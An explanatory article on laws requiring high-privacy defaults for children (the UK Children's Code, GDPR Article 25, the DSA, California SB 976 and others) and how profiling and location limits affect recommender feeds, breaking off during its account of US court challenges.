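# High-privacy defaults and location limits in online services, and what they do to recommender systems

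## Default settings, profiling and how a recommender uses personal data

A high-privacy default is an initial setting that shows a user's data to the fewest people and allows the fewest optional uses of it. Since 2020, a growing number of laws, codes and court orders have required online services to apply such defaults to children and teenagers. An early example is the United Kingdom's Children's Code, formally the Age Appropriate Design Code, which Parliament instructed the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's data protection regulator, to write. Under the Code, profiling and location tracking are off by default unless the service can show a compelling reason to leave them on.

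A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a user sees, such as the videos in a feed or the accounts an app suggests following. Most recommender systems depend on profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict a person's interests, behaviour or characteristics. Switching profiling off by default therefore removes much of the data the software normally uses, and the amount depends on the feed's design.

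### Why regulators act on the default

A default setting is the state a service is in before the user changes anything. The ICO's *Default settings*, a chapter of the Code, groups settings by whether the data goes to other users, the company itself, or third parties such as advertisers. For example, one setting might control whether strangers can see a profile, while another controls whether the company may use viewing history to arrange a feed. The second involves only the company, and a child may never notice that the choice exists.

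The regulator acts on defaults mainly because, according to the chapter, "many children will just accept whatever default settings you provide" and many never change them afterwards. A protective option deep in the menus helps only the children who look for it.

The full text of the Code, the ICO's *Age appropriate design*, observes that parents and children struggle to make informed choices about data, and that often their only real alternative is to stay off the service. The Code instead makes the provider responsible for protecting children's data. When the ICO published the Code, Tom Chivers of the privacy site ProPrivacy welcomed it but argued, in Computer Weekly's *ICO code sets out digital privacy standards for children*, that explaining the risks to children would be much more effective. The two approaches can be used together, though defaults also protect children who haven't been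 taught about the risks.

Turning profiling off by default is weaker than banning it, because users can still switch it on. A service may therefore keep the option of a personalised feed, which is ordered by predictions about the user based on stored data about them. It also needs a non-profiled feed, ordered without those predictions, for users who leave the setting unchanged.

### From Article 25 to the Children's Code

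Software engineers discussed building privacy into systems well before legislators required it. The main legal text in Europe is the *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the General Data Protection Regulation or GDPR. It has applied since May 2018, and the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. Article 25(1) requires whoever controls the data to build data protection principles into a system, both when planning it and while running it. One of these principles is data minimisation, which means a service may process only the personal data its purpose needs. The controller may take account of cost, the state of the art and the level of risk.

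Under paragraph 2, a service may by default process only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. This duty covers how much data the service collects, what it does with the data, how long it keeps the data and who can access it. Personal data must not become accessible to an indefinite number of people unless the individual acts to allow it. Paragraph 2 does not repeat the allowance for cost.

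In *Data Protection by Design and by Default*, Bygrave (2017) called these requirements more explicit and expansive than earlier EU law, but expected flaws in the Article, including weak incentives, to limit its influence on how people build systems. Paragraph 2 also leaves a gap, because what counts as necessary depends on the purpose, and the company states the purpose. If a company's stated purpose is "to show each user the videos they will enjoy most", a detailed viewing history starts to look necessary.

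The Children's Code narrows that gap for young users. The Data Protection Act 2018 required the ICO to produce it, and the draft of April 2019 already had high privacy by default and geolocation off in most circumstances, according to Wired-Gov's *ICO launches consultation on Code of Practice to help protect children online*. The final Code came into force in September 2020 and has applied in full since September 2021, after a transition period. Its 15 standards cover services that under-18s are likely to use, including services not aimed at them. The Code explains how the GDPR applies to children's data and is not a new law, but a company that ignores it will find it harder to show that it complies with the GDPR. Importantly for defaults, the Code separates the core service from everything optional, including personalisation beyond the core, and the child has to turn on each such use individually.

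Section 81 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since amended Article 25 itself, adding a duty to consider "children's higher protection matters": how best to protect and support children using the service, the fact that they may be less aware of the risks, and their different needs at different ages. 5Rights Foundation's *New UK data law* credits the amendment to Baroness Beeban Kidron, honorary president of 5Rights, a children's digital rights charity. Guidance for businesses, *Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online*, gives 5 February 2026 as the start date and says the change embeds principles such as high privacy by default in the UK GDPR. That reading is generous, because the new words attach to paragraph 1, on design, and require a service to take the matters into account without fixing any particular setting.

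### How a recommender builds a feed

Most large feeds follow a similar sequence of steps, though few companies publish the details. X, formerly Twitter, is the best documented because it released much of its code in 2023 and again in 2025 and 2026. It is only a rough guide to the apps teenagers use most, since a short-video service, for instance, will rely far more on watch time.

A service cannot score every item it holds for every user, so it first gathers a smaller pool of candidates. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced X's 2025 release and found a pool of about 1,700 posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and the rest come from other accounts through about 35 sources. To match posts from these sources to users, X uses, among other tools, similarity scores based on 145,000 communities into which it has grouped about 20 million accounts. Profiling can therefore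 take place before any ranking.

**Predicting responses.** For each candidate post, a model estimates how likely the user is to take each of several actions, such as liking it, replying to it or hiding it. The main model in the 2025 release predicted 15 kinds of engagement. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted walkthrough of the August 2026 code, the newer system predicts about sixty things, including how many seconds the user will spend looking at the post.

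**Combining the predictions.** The software then turns these estimates into one number. In its simplest form the score is a weighted sum:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Each p is the predicted probability that this user will take one action on this item, and each w is the weight the company gives that action. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe the probabilities as forecasts and the weights as the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth.

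The example below uses X's weights from August 2026. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) gives 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the link. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread on later changes by a user called Mick, gives −43.2 for "not interested" in the same month. The probabilities are invented. The user in the example follows a museum that has posted a photo, and does not follow a stranger who has posted an argument about football.

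| Action | Weight | Photo: probability | Photo: points | Argument: probability | Argument: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.150 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.06 | 0.300 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.080 |
| Not interested | −43.2 | 0.001 | −0.043 | 0.002 | −0.086 |
| **Score** | | | **0.177** | | **0.319** |

The argument ranks higher, although the user is six times as likely to like the photo. The weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of past reactions, so a reply weight of 5 does not mean that one reply on a post equals ten likes. Rare actions also need large weights to noticeably affect the score.

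The recommender first orders the feed by score, then adjusts the order using further rules. X multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user does not follow the account, which lowers the argument's score to 0.24, still above the photo's. Each further post by the same author loses more points, so that one person does not fill the page. Filters remove posts that the user has already seen or that break safety rules, and the software inserts advertisements among the rest.

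The service records whether the user scrolls past, lingers or replies. On X, the next search for candidates directly uses this recent history, along with a longer-lasting learned representation of the user. Companies can also use the records to train the shared model that makes predictions for everybody. Learning from these reactions is the main concern in the 5Rights Foundation's *Five years of the Children's Code*, because the more a system learns about children, the better it can keep them engaged.

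### What data enters, and what each setting cuts

A recommender uses six kinds of personal data. Account details include age, language and anything the user typed into a profile. Follows are the accounts the user has chosen to follow. Behavioural signals come from what the user does, and include watch time, clicks and pauses. Device data include the type of phone and its IP address, the number that identifies its internet connection. Location ranges from precise (a street or building) to coarse (a town or region). Inferred interests are conclusions the service draws from the other data.

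The Children's Code expressly covers inferences, which are easy to overlook because the user never supplied them. *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, a developer's blog post, describes a step in X's released code that guesses the viewer's gender and attaches a confidence score. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2025 code could log, by user ID, how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts each viewer received, although the logging was off by default and the labels did not affect ranking.

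Behavioural signals also differ from stated preferences, which are choices the user makes explicitly, such as following an account or picking a topic. The two can conflict. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which researchers surveyed 715 X users about their values and compared the answers with two of their feeds, one from accounts they followed and one chosen by the algorithm. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts at odds with a user's values than posts in line with them. People reply to things that annoy them, and the software counts the reply as interest. The study covered only X users, so the size of the gap on other services is unknown, but the finding weakens the assumption that behaviour is a more accurate record of what people want than their stated preferences.

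The table shows what a profiling-off and a location-off setting would normally remove at each stage.

| Stage | Personal data that enters | Profiling off | Location off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather candidates | Follows, chosen topics, inferred interests, location | **Cuts** matches based on past behaviour; follows and chosen topics can stay | **Cuts** "near you" items |
| Predict responses | Behavioural signals, inferred interests, account details, device data, location | **Cuts** stored history and inferences, the largest loss | **Cuts** location as an input |
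| Combine into a score | Usually nothing new, though some weights vary by user | Little direct effect | No direct effect |
| Order the feed | Follows, blocks, mutes, posts already seen | Blocks and mutes stay; the record of seen posts is a borderline case | **Cuts** sorting by distance |
| Learn from the reaction | Watch time, clicks and replies, tied to an account or device | **Cuts** updates to the user's profile; training of the shared model is disputable | **Cuts** location stored with each reaction |

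A service that changes only the final ordering of a feed, for example from "recommended" to "newest first", may still choose the candidate items by inferred interest and record every pause, even though the feed looks non-profiled to the user.

A service can learn a user's location in several ways. Turning off the phone's location permission stops satellite positioning, but every request still includes an IP address, which often reveals the user's region. xAI's *x-algorithm*, the published description of X's newer system, lists the IP address among the data the software fetches when it builds a feed, along with followed topics, mutual follows and the history of posts already served. A location-off setting has to specify which sources of location data it blocks.

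Outside X, little is public about how recommenders use personal data. In 2024 the ICO ran an eleven-week call for evidence on children's data in recommender systems and on the data of under-13s, and received 20 responses.

### Engagement as an objective, personal data as an input

A recommender uses inputs, such as a user's viewing history, to increase a chosen objective, usually engagement. A rule can restrict either the inputs or the objective without restricting the other, though people often refer to both as "the algorithm" in public debate.

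Suppose the service drops this user's history and predicts from the average user instead, who has a 0.08 chance of liking the museum photo, a 0.015 chance of replying to the football argument and a 0.001 chance of copying its link. With the other figures unchanged, the photo scores 0.067 and the argument 0.034, so the photo now comes first. The feed still rewards engagement with the same weights, but it no longer uses data about this person.

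Restoring the history and setting the weights for replies and copied links to zero gives the photo a score of 0.107 and the argument a score of −0.061. The order is the same as in the non-profiled version, but the service is again processing all the personal data it had at the start.

The Children's Code's default on profiling mainly limits the personal data a recommender uses, so a service could still show every child whatever keeps the average child watching longest. A company could obey a rule against maximising time spent and still build detailed profiles for some other goal. Even a well-meant objective can need sensitive data. The Stanford-led team's browser extension, for example, re-ranks X by the user's stated values, so it needs data on those values.

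Changing a recommender's objective can also take more than adjusting a few weights. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 ranking in a simulation, calibrated on posts about the 2024 US election, and found that new weights did little to reduce the advantage of low-credibility sources and sometimes widened it. A different scoring rule, which held a post back until the model predicted enough replies and quotations, reduced the advantage substantially. Because the users were simulated and Li and Gao measured credibility by the websites that posts linked to, the study is better evidence about how the scoring works than about how people behave.

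The weights are also hard to write rules about. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted in 2023 that platforms adjust them frequently. X's weight for a reply was 13.5 in 2023 and 5 by August 2026. By Mick's reading in December, the weight for a like had gone from 0.5 to 0.708 and the weight for "not interested" from −43.2 to −55.72.

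## What the rules require of default settings, profiling and location

Because platforms change their weights so often, legislators and regulators have mostly written rules about what data a recommender may use and who decides whether it may use that data. The rules differ in which services and users they cover, what must be off by default, who may turn it on and which exceptions a service can claim. They also differ in legal force. The Children's Code is a statutory code, Canada's equivalent is a regulator's guidance, and the strictest text, the proposed EU KIDS Act, is not yet law.

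### The Children's Code: off unless there is a compelling reason

The Children's Code requires high-privacy defaults in standard 7 for settings in general, standard 10 for geolocation and standard 12 for profiling. Standard 10 also requires an obvious sign whenever location tracking is active, and any option that shows a child's location to other people must return to off at the end of each session. Under standard 12, even if a child turns profiling on, the service may profile them only if it has measures to protect them from harmful effects, especially content that damages their health or wellbeing.

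The ICO expects a separate setting for each type of profiling and rejects catch-all purposes such as "providing a personalised service". In its example of acceptable practice, one switch controls whether browsing history is used to recommend videos and another controls whether it is used to choose advertisements. It also describes a music service that lets users search for tracks, recommends tracks based on their past listening and shows them what others are playing. Each element needs different data, so a child should be able to search without agreeing to the recommendations.

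A service needs no privacy setting for data that its core function depends on, because turning the processing off would leave the child with nothing to use. A map app needs the user's location to give directions, but it may not keep tracking the child after the app is closed. The ICO counts profiling as core only if it is "completely intrinsic to the service", and warns that it will look very carefully at such claims. A video app would struggle to meet that test, since search and followed accounts still work without a viewing history.

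The "compelling reason" exception leaves the setting in place but lets it start on. The service has to demonstrate the reason, taking account of the best interests of the child. The Code's examples are modest:

- A service may profile a disabled child to recognise a continuing need for subtitles or signing.
- A news provider may be able to justify profiling for its news feed, because children have a right to information. The argument is stronger if the provider has editorial control and follows a recognised press or broadcasting code.
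- A service may be able to argue for leaving location on to measure demand for regional services, if the measurement is unintrusive enough.

None of these examples depends on children enjoying the service more or using it for longer. The ICO expects non-essential profiling features with a commercial purpose to be off by default. Behavioural advertising needs its own setting, even if it funds the service, except in rare cases such as a voucher app where the offers are the service. The Code allows some protective processing without a setting, including profiling to prevent sexual exploitation or to check age. But a service can't reuse data it collected for protection for another purpose, so a platform can't justify a personalised feed by arguing that it has to profile children to keep harmful videos away from them.

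The child decides whether to turn an optional setting on, although a service that relies on consent needs a parent's consent for a child under 13. Once the setting is on, the service is responsible for what it recommends, and the ICO holds it to a higher standard than if the child had searched for the same video. A service that cannot put suitable safeguards in place must stop children from turning the setting on.

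The text of the Code has not changed since 2020. All the data protection provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act are now in force, according to *Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online*. A legal briefing on Mondaq predicts that the ICO will revise the Code later, and any revision must go before Parliament. Enforcement against recommenders has been slow. The ICO's *Children's code strategy progress update* (2025) reports that the regulator was still defending an appeal by TikTok against a notice demanding information about how it uses children's data in its recommender systems. The ICO has fined Reddit and Imgur over children's data. 5Rights Foundation wants the government to put the Code into primary legislation to give the regulator a firmer basis for acting.

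### Similar defaults in Canada, the EU, California and Australia

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Children's privacy code* (2026), published on 20 October, covers services directed at children or likely to attract them. It calls for the "highest available" privacy setting by default, a stricter wording than the UK's "high". By default, services should neither gather nor use a child's location, and strangers should not be able to see the child's profile. Each optional feature needs a separate, express opt-in.

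The Canadian text goes further on profiling than some accounts suggest. *Canada launches Children's Privacy Code for stronger protections* (Kervin, 2026) describes profiling as off by default, which would let a child turn it on. The Commissioner's own summary instead says organisations should not build profiles on children from their personal information. It does not rule profiling out completely, because it also covers automated decisions that rely on profiling, where the child's best interests should come first. If a company offered a 14-year-old a personalised feed as an opt-in, the rules on consent would support it but the rule on profiles would weigh against it.

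The Canadian Privacy Law Blog's *Canada's New Children's Privacy Code* (2026), by a privacy lawyer, explains that the Code calls for a parent's consent up to the age of 12 and generally the young person's own from 13, though capacity matters more than the exact birthday. The lawyer also stresses that the Code is guidance on PIPEDA, Canada's private-sector privacy law, and that the courts decide what PIPEDA requires. Under the Code, organisations "must" obtain meaningful consent and limit what they collect, but "should" set protective defaults and avoid profiling. *Bill C-36 and Canadian Privacy Reform* (Gittens, Promislow and colleagues, 2026) reports that a bill introduced in June would repeal and replace PIPEDA's private-sector regime.

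The EU combines a broad binding duty with detailed voluntary advice. Article 28 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), its main law on online platforms, requires platforms accessible to minors to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. Taylor Wessing's *European Commission guidelines on protection of minors under the Digital Services Act* (2025) notes that the article also bans advertising based on profiling when the platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. Consent from the child or a parent does not lift the ban.

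In July 2025 the European Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines on the broader duty. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) lists private accounts by default and changes to recommender systems among their measures. The guidelines also advise platforms to turn off location access by default and to give a minor's explicit choices priority over behavioural signals when ranking items. The Commission adds that age checks cannot replace the other measures.

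The guidelines apply to a platform if its terms allow minors, if minors are its main audience, or if the provider knows that some of its users are minors. According to 5Rights Foundation's *Analysis of the Guidelines to Article 28.1 of the Digital Services Act* (2025), they also apply to a platform that bans minors in its terms but has no effective measures to keep them out. Micro and small enterprises are exempt unless the Commission has designated them as very large platforms. The European Commission uses the guidelines to assess compliance with Article 28, but following them is voluntary and does not guarantee compliance. A platform therefore does not breach the guidelines just by keeping profiling on for teenagers, but it has to show that its other measures meet the Article 28 duty.

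California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act borrowed heavily from the UK Code, but part of it is blocked for now. According to *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a note by the law firm Cooley on a March 2026 appeal ruling, the state may require services to set children's privacy settings high by default and to show a signal while collecting a child's precise location. Cooley does not list the Act's limit on collecting precise location by default among the blocked provisions. The restriction on profiling by default remains blocked because the court found terms such as "best interests of children" too vague.

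The UK exception depends on almost the same phrase. British regulators can explain it through guidance and examples, whereas the California Act requires companies to judge it in advance for children as a group. The phrase also appears in California's default-settings duty, which allows a different default if the business has a compelling reason in children's best interests. NetChoice, the trade group that brought the case, did not challenge that duty specifically, so the wording stands there for now.

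A 2024 amendment to Australia's Privacy Act requires the Information Commissioner to register a Children's Online Privacy Code by 10 December 2026. The law covers social media and many other online services that children are likely to use, but excludes health services. It sets no default for profiling or location. It leaves the Commissioner to apply the general privacy principles to children, so companies have to look to the registered Code for the actual settings.

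### California's SB 976: a parent's consent for a personalised feed

Unlike the codes, California's Senate Bill 976, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, defines a kind of feed and bars services from giving it to minors unless a parent agrees. The definition is precise enough for an engineer to check a design against it, and the *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) of the US District Court for the Northern District of California sets it out in detail.

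SB 976 defines an "addictive feed" as a website, app or online service, or part of one, that shows a user "multiple pieces of media generated or shared by users", either together or one after another. The service must recommend, select or prioritise those items using information that the user provided or that is otherwise associated with the user or their device. A feed can meet this definition whether or not it causes compulsive use, and the companies challenging the Act call these feeds "personalized". SB 976 restricts a recommender's inputs but not its objective.

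The definition applies if the service uses the information "in whole or in part", so a feed sorted newest-first still counts if the software selected the candidate items by inferred interest. The words "or otherwise associated with" cover watch time, IP addresses and guesses about the user, as well as anything the user typed. But the media must come from users, so a streaming company that recommends only its own programmes appears to fall outside the definition, even if it bases the recommendations on years of viewing history.

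The Act then lists seven exemptions. The examples below are illustrations, and the courts have not ruled on them.

1. **Information the service does not keep.** The information must not be persistently associated with the user or device, and must not rely on the user's history on the platform. An app could use the time zone of the current visit and then discard it.
2. **Search terms not tied to the user or device.** Someone who types "fractions" can get videos about fractions. The app cannot save the search and add maths videos to the same person's feed the next day.
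3. **Settings and technical information.** This covers privacy and accessibility settings, technical details of the device, and signals about whether the user is a minor. An app could favour subtitled videos for someone who has switched subtitles on.
4. **Express requests.** The user must have "expressly and unambiguously" asked for the item or the creator's work, or asked the service to block it, raise it or lower it. Following an account or muting one fits, and lingering on a video does not. A like is harder to classify, because many people use it to thank the creator without asking for more.
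5. **Private messages.** Direct, private communications between users are exempt.
6. **The next item in a series.** An app may offer part four after part three if both belong to an existing sequence by the same creator and the next part does not play automatically.
7. **Compliance with the Act.** A service may select or order items where it needs to do so to obey the Act itself.

These exemptions allow a feed built from followed accounts but exclude nearly all the behavioural signals a recommender normally uses. The recommender can use stated preferences only if the user has expressed them explicitly enough.

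The ban applies to services that offer an addictive feed as a significant part of the service. An operator may show a minor such a feed if it has verifiable parental consent or does not actually know the user is a minor. From 1 January 2027, it must also follow the Attorney General's regulations on assessing age. Even a 17-year-old cannot switch the feed on alone, and the Act has no equivalent to the UK's "compelling reason" exception.

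After parents consent, the operator must still let them limit the child's time on the feed, with one hour a day as the starting limit. It must also let them set a default feed that uses no information about the user except age or status as a minor. Read literally, this setting is stricter than the exemptions, because the accounts a child follows are information the child provided. An operator may therefore need one non-profiled feed that uses follows, for children whose parents have not consented, and another that ignores them, for children whose parents choose the stricter setting.

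In August 2026 the federal court refused requests from Meta, TikTok and Google to suspend these feed provisions while their lawsuits continue.

New York's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act, signed in June 2024, uses a similar definition and requires verifiable parental consent before a service shows an addictive feed to someone under 18. It exempts, among other things, media the user has expressly requested and responses to a specific search. Without a parent's consent, a service may not send minors notifications about such a feed between midnight and 6 a.m. The state Attorney General proposed detailed rules in September 2025, and the Act takes effect 180 days after the rules are final.

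### A second feed on offer: Article 38 and the Meta settlement

Other rules allow a personalised feed by default but require an alternative. Article 38 of the DSA requires very large online platforms and search engines to provide at least one option for each of their recommender systems that does not rely on profiling, as the GDPR defines it. These are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the first to be designated have had to comply since August 2023.

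The Article protects adults as well as children, unlike the children's codes, but its protection is weaker because a user who never opens the menu keeps the personalised feed. The duty covers "each" recommender system, so a platform with a main feed, a short-video tab and account suggestions has to provide an alternative for each.

The Meta settlement of August 2026 has the same structure for teenagers. A coalition of attorneys general sued Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, in 2023. They alleged that it designed features that drove compulsive use by young people, misled the public about the risks and illegally collected data from children under 13. The trial began on 18 August 2026. Eight days later, the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) announced terms agreed with 51 attorneys general. The terms take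 effect through a consent judgment, a court order that both sides have accepted. The court had not yet approved the agreement when it was announced.

Under the terms, Meta pays the states up to $17 billion over ten years. The conduct terms cover users under 18 on Facebook and Instagram, and the announcement gives no end date for them. Meta must set a two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. If other platforms agree to similar terms, the limit falls to one hour and the block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta may not show under-18s the number of likes or offer them filters that imitate cosmetic procedures. It must also accept an independent auditor and use stronger checks to detect minors.

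The states obtained protective defaults for time and notifications, but the non-personalised feed is only an option for the teenager. The settlement also does not replace state law. In California, Meta could offer the option as agreed and still breach SB 976 if it showed a known minor the personalised feed without a parent's consent.

### The proposed EU KIDS Act

The European Commission unveiled the EU KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. Most news coverage focused on its age limits. Children under 13 could not have social media accounts, and 13- and 14-year-olds could use only limited accounts accessed through a parent's account. Smalley (2026), in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*, calls these "mini accounts" and reports a cap of one hour of screen time a day.

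In *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, the media scholar Stephan Dreyer argues that the age limit is a small part of the draft. He counts more than 40 articles and describes a long list of compulsory design rules for social networks, video-sharing platforms, games, app stores and AI chatbots. As an EU regulation, the act would apply directly in every member state, and national governments would have few chances to depart from it.

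LaCasse reports in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* that the act would ban "profiling-based recommender feeds" for minors, along with infinite scrolling, reward tricks and push notifications during sleeping hours. The duties would apply to very large platforms that offer social media, video sharing, games or AI chatbots to under-18s. If the final text matches LaCasse's description, it would go further than every rule above, because neither a 17-year-old nor a parent could turn the personalised feed on. Platforms would have to prove that their services are safe by design, with fines of up to 6% of global annual revenue.

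The main dispute about the proposal concerns overlap with existing law. Daniel Friedlaender of CCIA Europe, a technology lobby group, told Reuters that the Act's duplication of existing rules weakens protection for children. Galissaire also describes it as another layer on an already dense set of rules, and expects the forthcoming Digital Fairness Act to address many of the same design practices. The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* lists a coherent framework among its aims. The objection has some force on enforcement, since a platform could face two procedures over one feature. It is less persuasive on the feed itself, because the current guidelines are voluntary and Article 38 requires only an option, so a binding ban would go further than either.

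The proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states, and its wording may change before then.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Who is covered | What must be off | Who may turn it on | Exceptions | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Children's Code | Services under-18s are likely to use | Profiling, geolocation and other optional uses of data | The child; a parent's consent too under 13 if the service relies on consent | Core service; compelling reason; legal and child-protection duties | In force; revision expected |
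| Canada's Children's Privacy Code | Services aimed at children or likely to attract them | Location and public profiles; services should avoid profiling | Generally the young person from 13, a parent below that | Data the service directly needs | Guidance since October 2026; bill to replace PIPEDA's private-sector rules introduced in June |
| DSA Article 28 and guidelines | Platforms accessible to minors, except most small firms | Profiled advertising; under the guidelines, public accounts and location access | Advertising: nobody. Most other settings: the minor | Measures must be proportionate | Article in force; guidelines voluntary |
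| DSA Article 38 | Very large platforms and search engines, users of all ages | Nothing, but each recommender needs a non-profiled option | The user chooses between feeds | None | In force |
| EU KIDS Act | Very large social, video, game and AI chatbot services used by minors | Profiled feeds, infinite scroll, night-time notifications | Nobody, as reported | Depend on the final text | Proposal |
| California SB 976 | Services with an addictive feed as a significant part; known minors | Addictive feeds | A parent | Seven exemptions | Court refused to suspend feed provisions in August 2026; age rules due 1 January 2027 |
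| California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act | Online services children are likely to use | Low-privacy settings and precise location; the profiling limit is blocked | The child | Compelling reason; location the service strictly needs | Partly enforceable since March 2026 |
| New York SAFE for Kids Act | Services with an addictive feed as a significant part; under-18s | Addictive feeds and overnight notifications about them | A parent | Similar to SB 976 | Rules proposed September 2025; Act applies 180 days after final rules |
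| Australia's Children's Online Privacy Code | Social media and many other services children are likely to use | For the Code to set | For the Code to set | Health services fall outside | Registration deadline 10 December 2026 |
| Meta settlement | Under-18s on Facebook and Instagram | Overnight use and most night and school-day notifications; the personalised feed can stay on | A parent lifts time limits; the teenager chooses the feed | None announced for the feed | Announced August 2026, subject to court approval |

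The rules on feeds fall into three main types. The UK Code requires services to keep profiling off unless they can justify it, and California's blocked provision and the Canadian guidance are broadly similar. SB 976 and the New York Act allow a personalised feed only with a parent's consent. Article 38 and the Meta settlement require an alternative feed but don't make it the default. The EU KIDS Act would add an outright ban, and the Article 28 guidelines mix several approaches.

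### One video app under three rules

Suppose a video app has 60 million monthly users in the EU and many more in the UK and California. Users post the videos, which start only when someone taps them. The app knows the ages of three 15-year-olds, who live in London, Berlin and San José. The London teenager has the protection of the Children's Code, the Berlin teenager that of Article 38 and the San José teenager that of SB 976. The company wants one design for all three and considers these options:

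- **Personalised first.** The app opens on a personalised feed, and a non-profiled one is a tap away.
- **Child's switch.** The app opens on videos from followed accounts and a list of the country's most-watched videos. The teenager can turn on a personalised feed after reading a short explanation, and the app filters harmful videos out of it.
- **Parent's switch.** A parent consents at sign-up and the app then opens on a personalised feed. Only the parent can change the feed or the one-hour daily limit.

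| Design | London: Children's Code | Berlin: Article 38 | San José: SB 976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised first | Breach | Lawful | Breach |
| Child's switch | Lawful | Lawful | Breach once the teenager turns it on |
| Parent's switch | Breach | Probable breach | Lawful |

A feed that is personalised by default meets Article 38 because users can choose one that doesn't use profiling. It breaks the rules in London because profiling is on from the start and the app has no compelling reason for it, and in San José because no parent has agreed to it.

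With the "child's switch", the starting feed satisfies all three rules. SB 976 exempts the followed accounts as express requests, and the most-watched list uses no information about the individual except the country, which the app can work out again at each visit. If the San José teenager turns personalisation on, the feed becomes unlawful in California, even though the same choice makes profiling lawful in London.

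The "parent's switch" has the opposite problem. In California it provides the parental consent that the law requires. In London, under the Code, the child should select and activate each optional use, and a parent's agreement at sign-up doesn't make a commercial feature a compelling reason. In Berlin the teenager can't choose a non-profiled option themselves, which probably fails Article 38.

A single design satisfies all three if the app opens on the non-profiled feed and personalises it only after both the teenager and a parent agree. The drawback is that teenagers outside California would need a parent's permission that their own law does not require. A 17-year-old in London could otherwise decide alone, and under Canada's Code, services should also respect teenagers' growing independence.

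Even a non-profiled feed can comply with one rule and not another, because the definitions differ. Suppose the app's alternative feed sorts videos by the town each user typed into their profile. The software makes no prediction about the person, so the company could reasonably argue that the feed involves no profiling under the GDPR and offer it as the alternative required by Article 38 of the DSA. Under SB 976, however, the feed counts as addictive because it uses stored information that the user provided, and the user never asked for videos from that town. The company could not show it to a known minor in California without a parent's consent.

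The company could instead apply a different design in each place. It would then need at least coarse location, enough to tell whether each user is in London, Berlin or San José, before it could decide which protective defaults apply.

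## Court challenges to the rules in the United States

The defaults a service must apply in California also depend on the courts, because technology companies have challenged both of the state's laws on young users' feeds and data. Their two main objections are that selecting and ordering posts is the platform's own speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects from government interference, and that some of the rules are too vague for a company to know what they forbid.

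Nearly all the rulings so far decide whether to grant a preliminary injunction, an order that stops the state from enforcing a law while the case continues. A company seeking one has to show that it will probably win. A judge's refusal to grant one is not a final ruling that the law is constitutional.

### Moody v. NetChoice and the first case against SB 976

In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court considered whether a feed is speech. Florida and Texas had restricted how large platforms moderate posts, and NetChoice, the trade group that later challenged SB 976, sued both states. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion likened the moderation choices behind Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage to a newspaper's editorial decisions about what to print. Under this reasoning, Texas was interfering with the platforms' speech by forcing them to carry and promote posts they objected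 to.

Kagan wrote in a footnote that the Court was not dealing with feeds "whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online" and apply no content standards of their own. Justice Amy Coney Barrett also raised this situation in a separate opinion, asking what would follow if an algorithm just showed each user whatever it predicted the user would like.

The Court also made it harder to challenge a whole law at once. In such a "facial" challenge, the challenger must work out everything the law applies to and show that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. In an "as-applied" challenge, a company argues only that the law is unconstitutional when applied to its own service.

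In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, agreed with the trial judge that the feed provisions of SB 976 should not be blocked. The judges said that feeds range from those that express a platform's own message to those that reflect users' preferences back to them. NetChoice's case failed largely because it had not shown where most of the feeds covered by the Act fall in this range. It also could not sue on its members' behalf, since the answer depends on how each company's system works. The privacy group EPIC, which filed briefs supporting the law, says the judges noted that ranking by behavioural profiling is probably not expressive, but they did not decide where any particular feed falls.

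The Ninth Circuit did block SB 976's requirement to hide like counts from minors by default. According to Particle.news' *Ninth Circuit Largely Upholds California Law Curbing ‘Addictive’ Social Media Feeds*, the court found that the rule regulated content and was not the least restrictive way to protect children. For now, the display of like counts therefore has more legal protection than the ordering of posts. An earlier injunction still blocks the Act's limits on notifications and its requirement that services publish how many minors use them.

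### The companies' case: people design the feed, and the feed has a message

On 13 November 2025, Meta, TikTok and Google, which owns YouTube, each sued over their own feeds. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), Meta bases its argument on the employees who build the system. They write the content standards, decide what counts as low quality and design algorithms to apply those decisions to billions of posts. Some of these choices do not depend on the individual user. For example, Meta demotes clickbait, shows new work by small creators to gradually larger audiences and avoids running several videos in a row by the same person.

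The companies also argue that the finished feed conveys a message. Meta says its message is that its services reflect each user's interests and that it wants people to talk openly about what matters to them. TikTok says its message is that a video fits the company's values and that "we think you will find it informative and/or entertaining".

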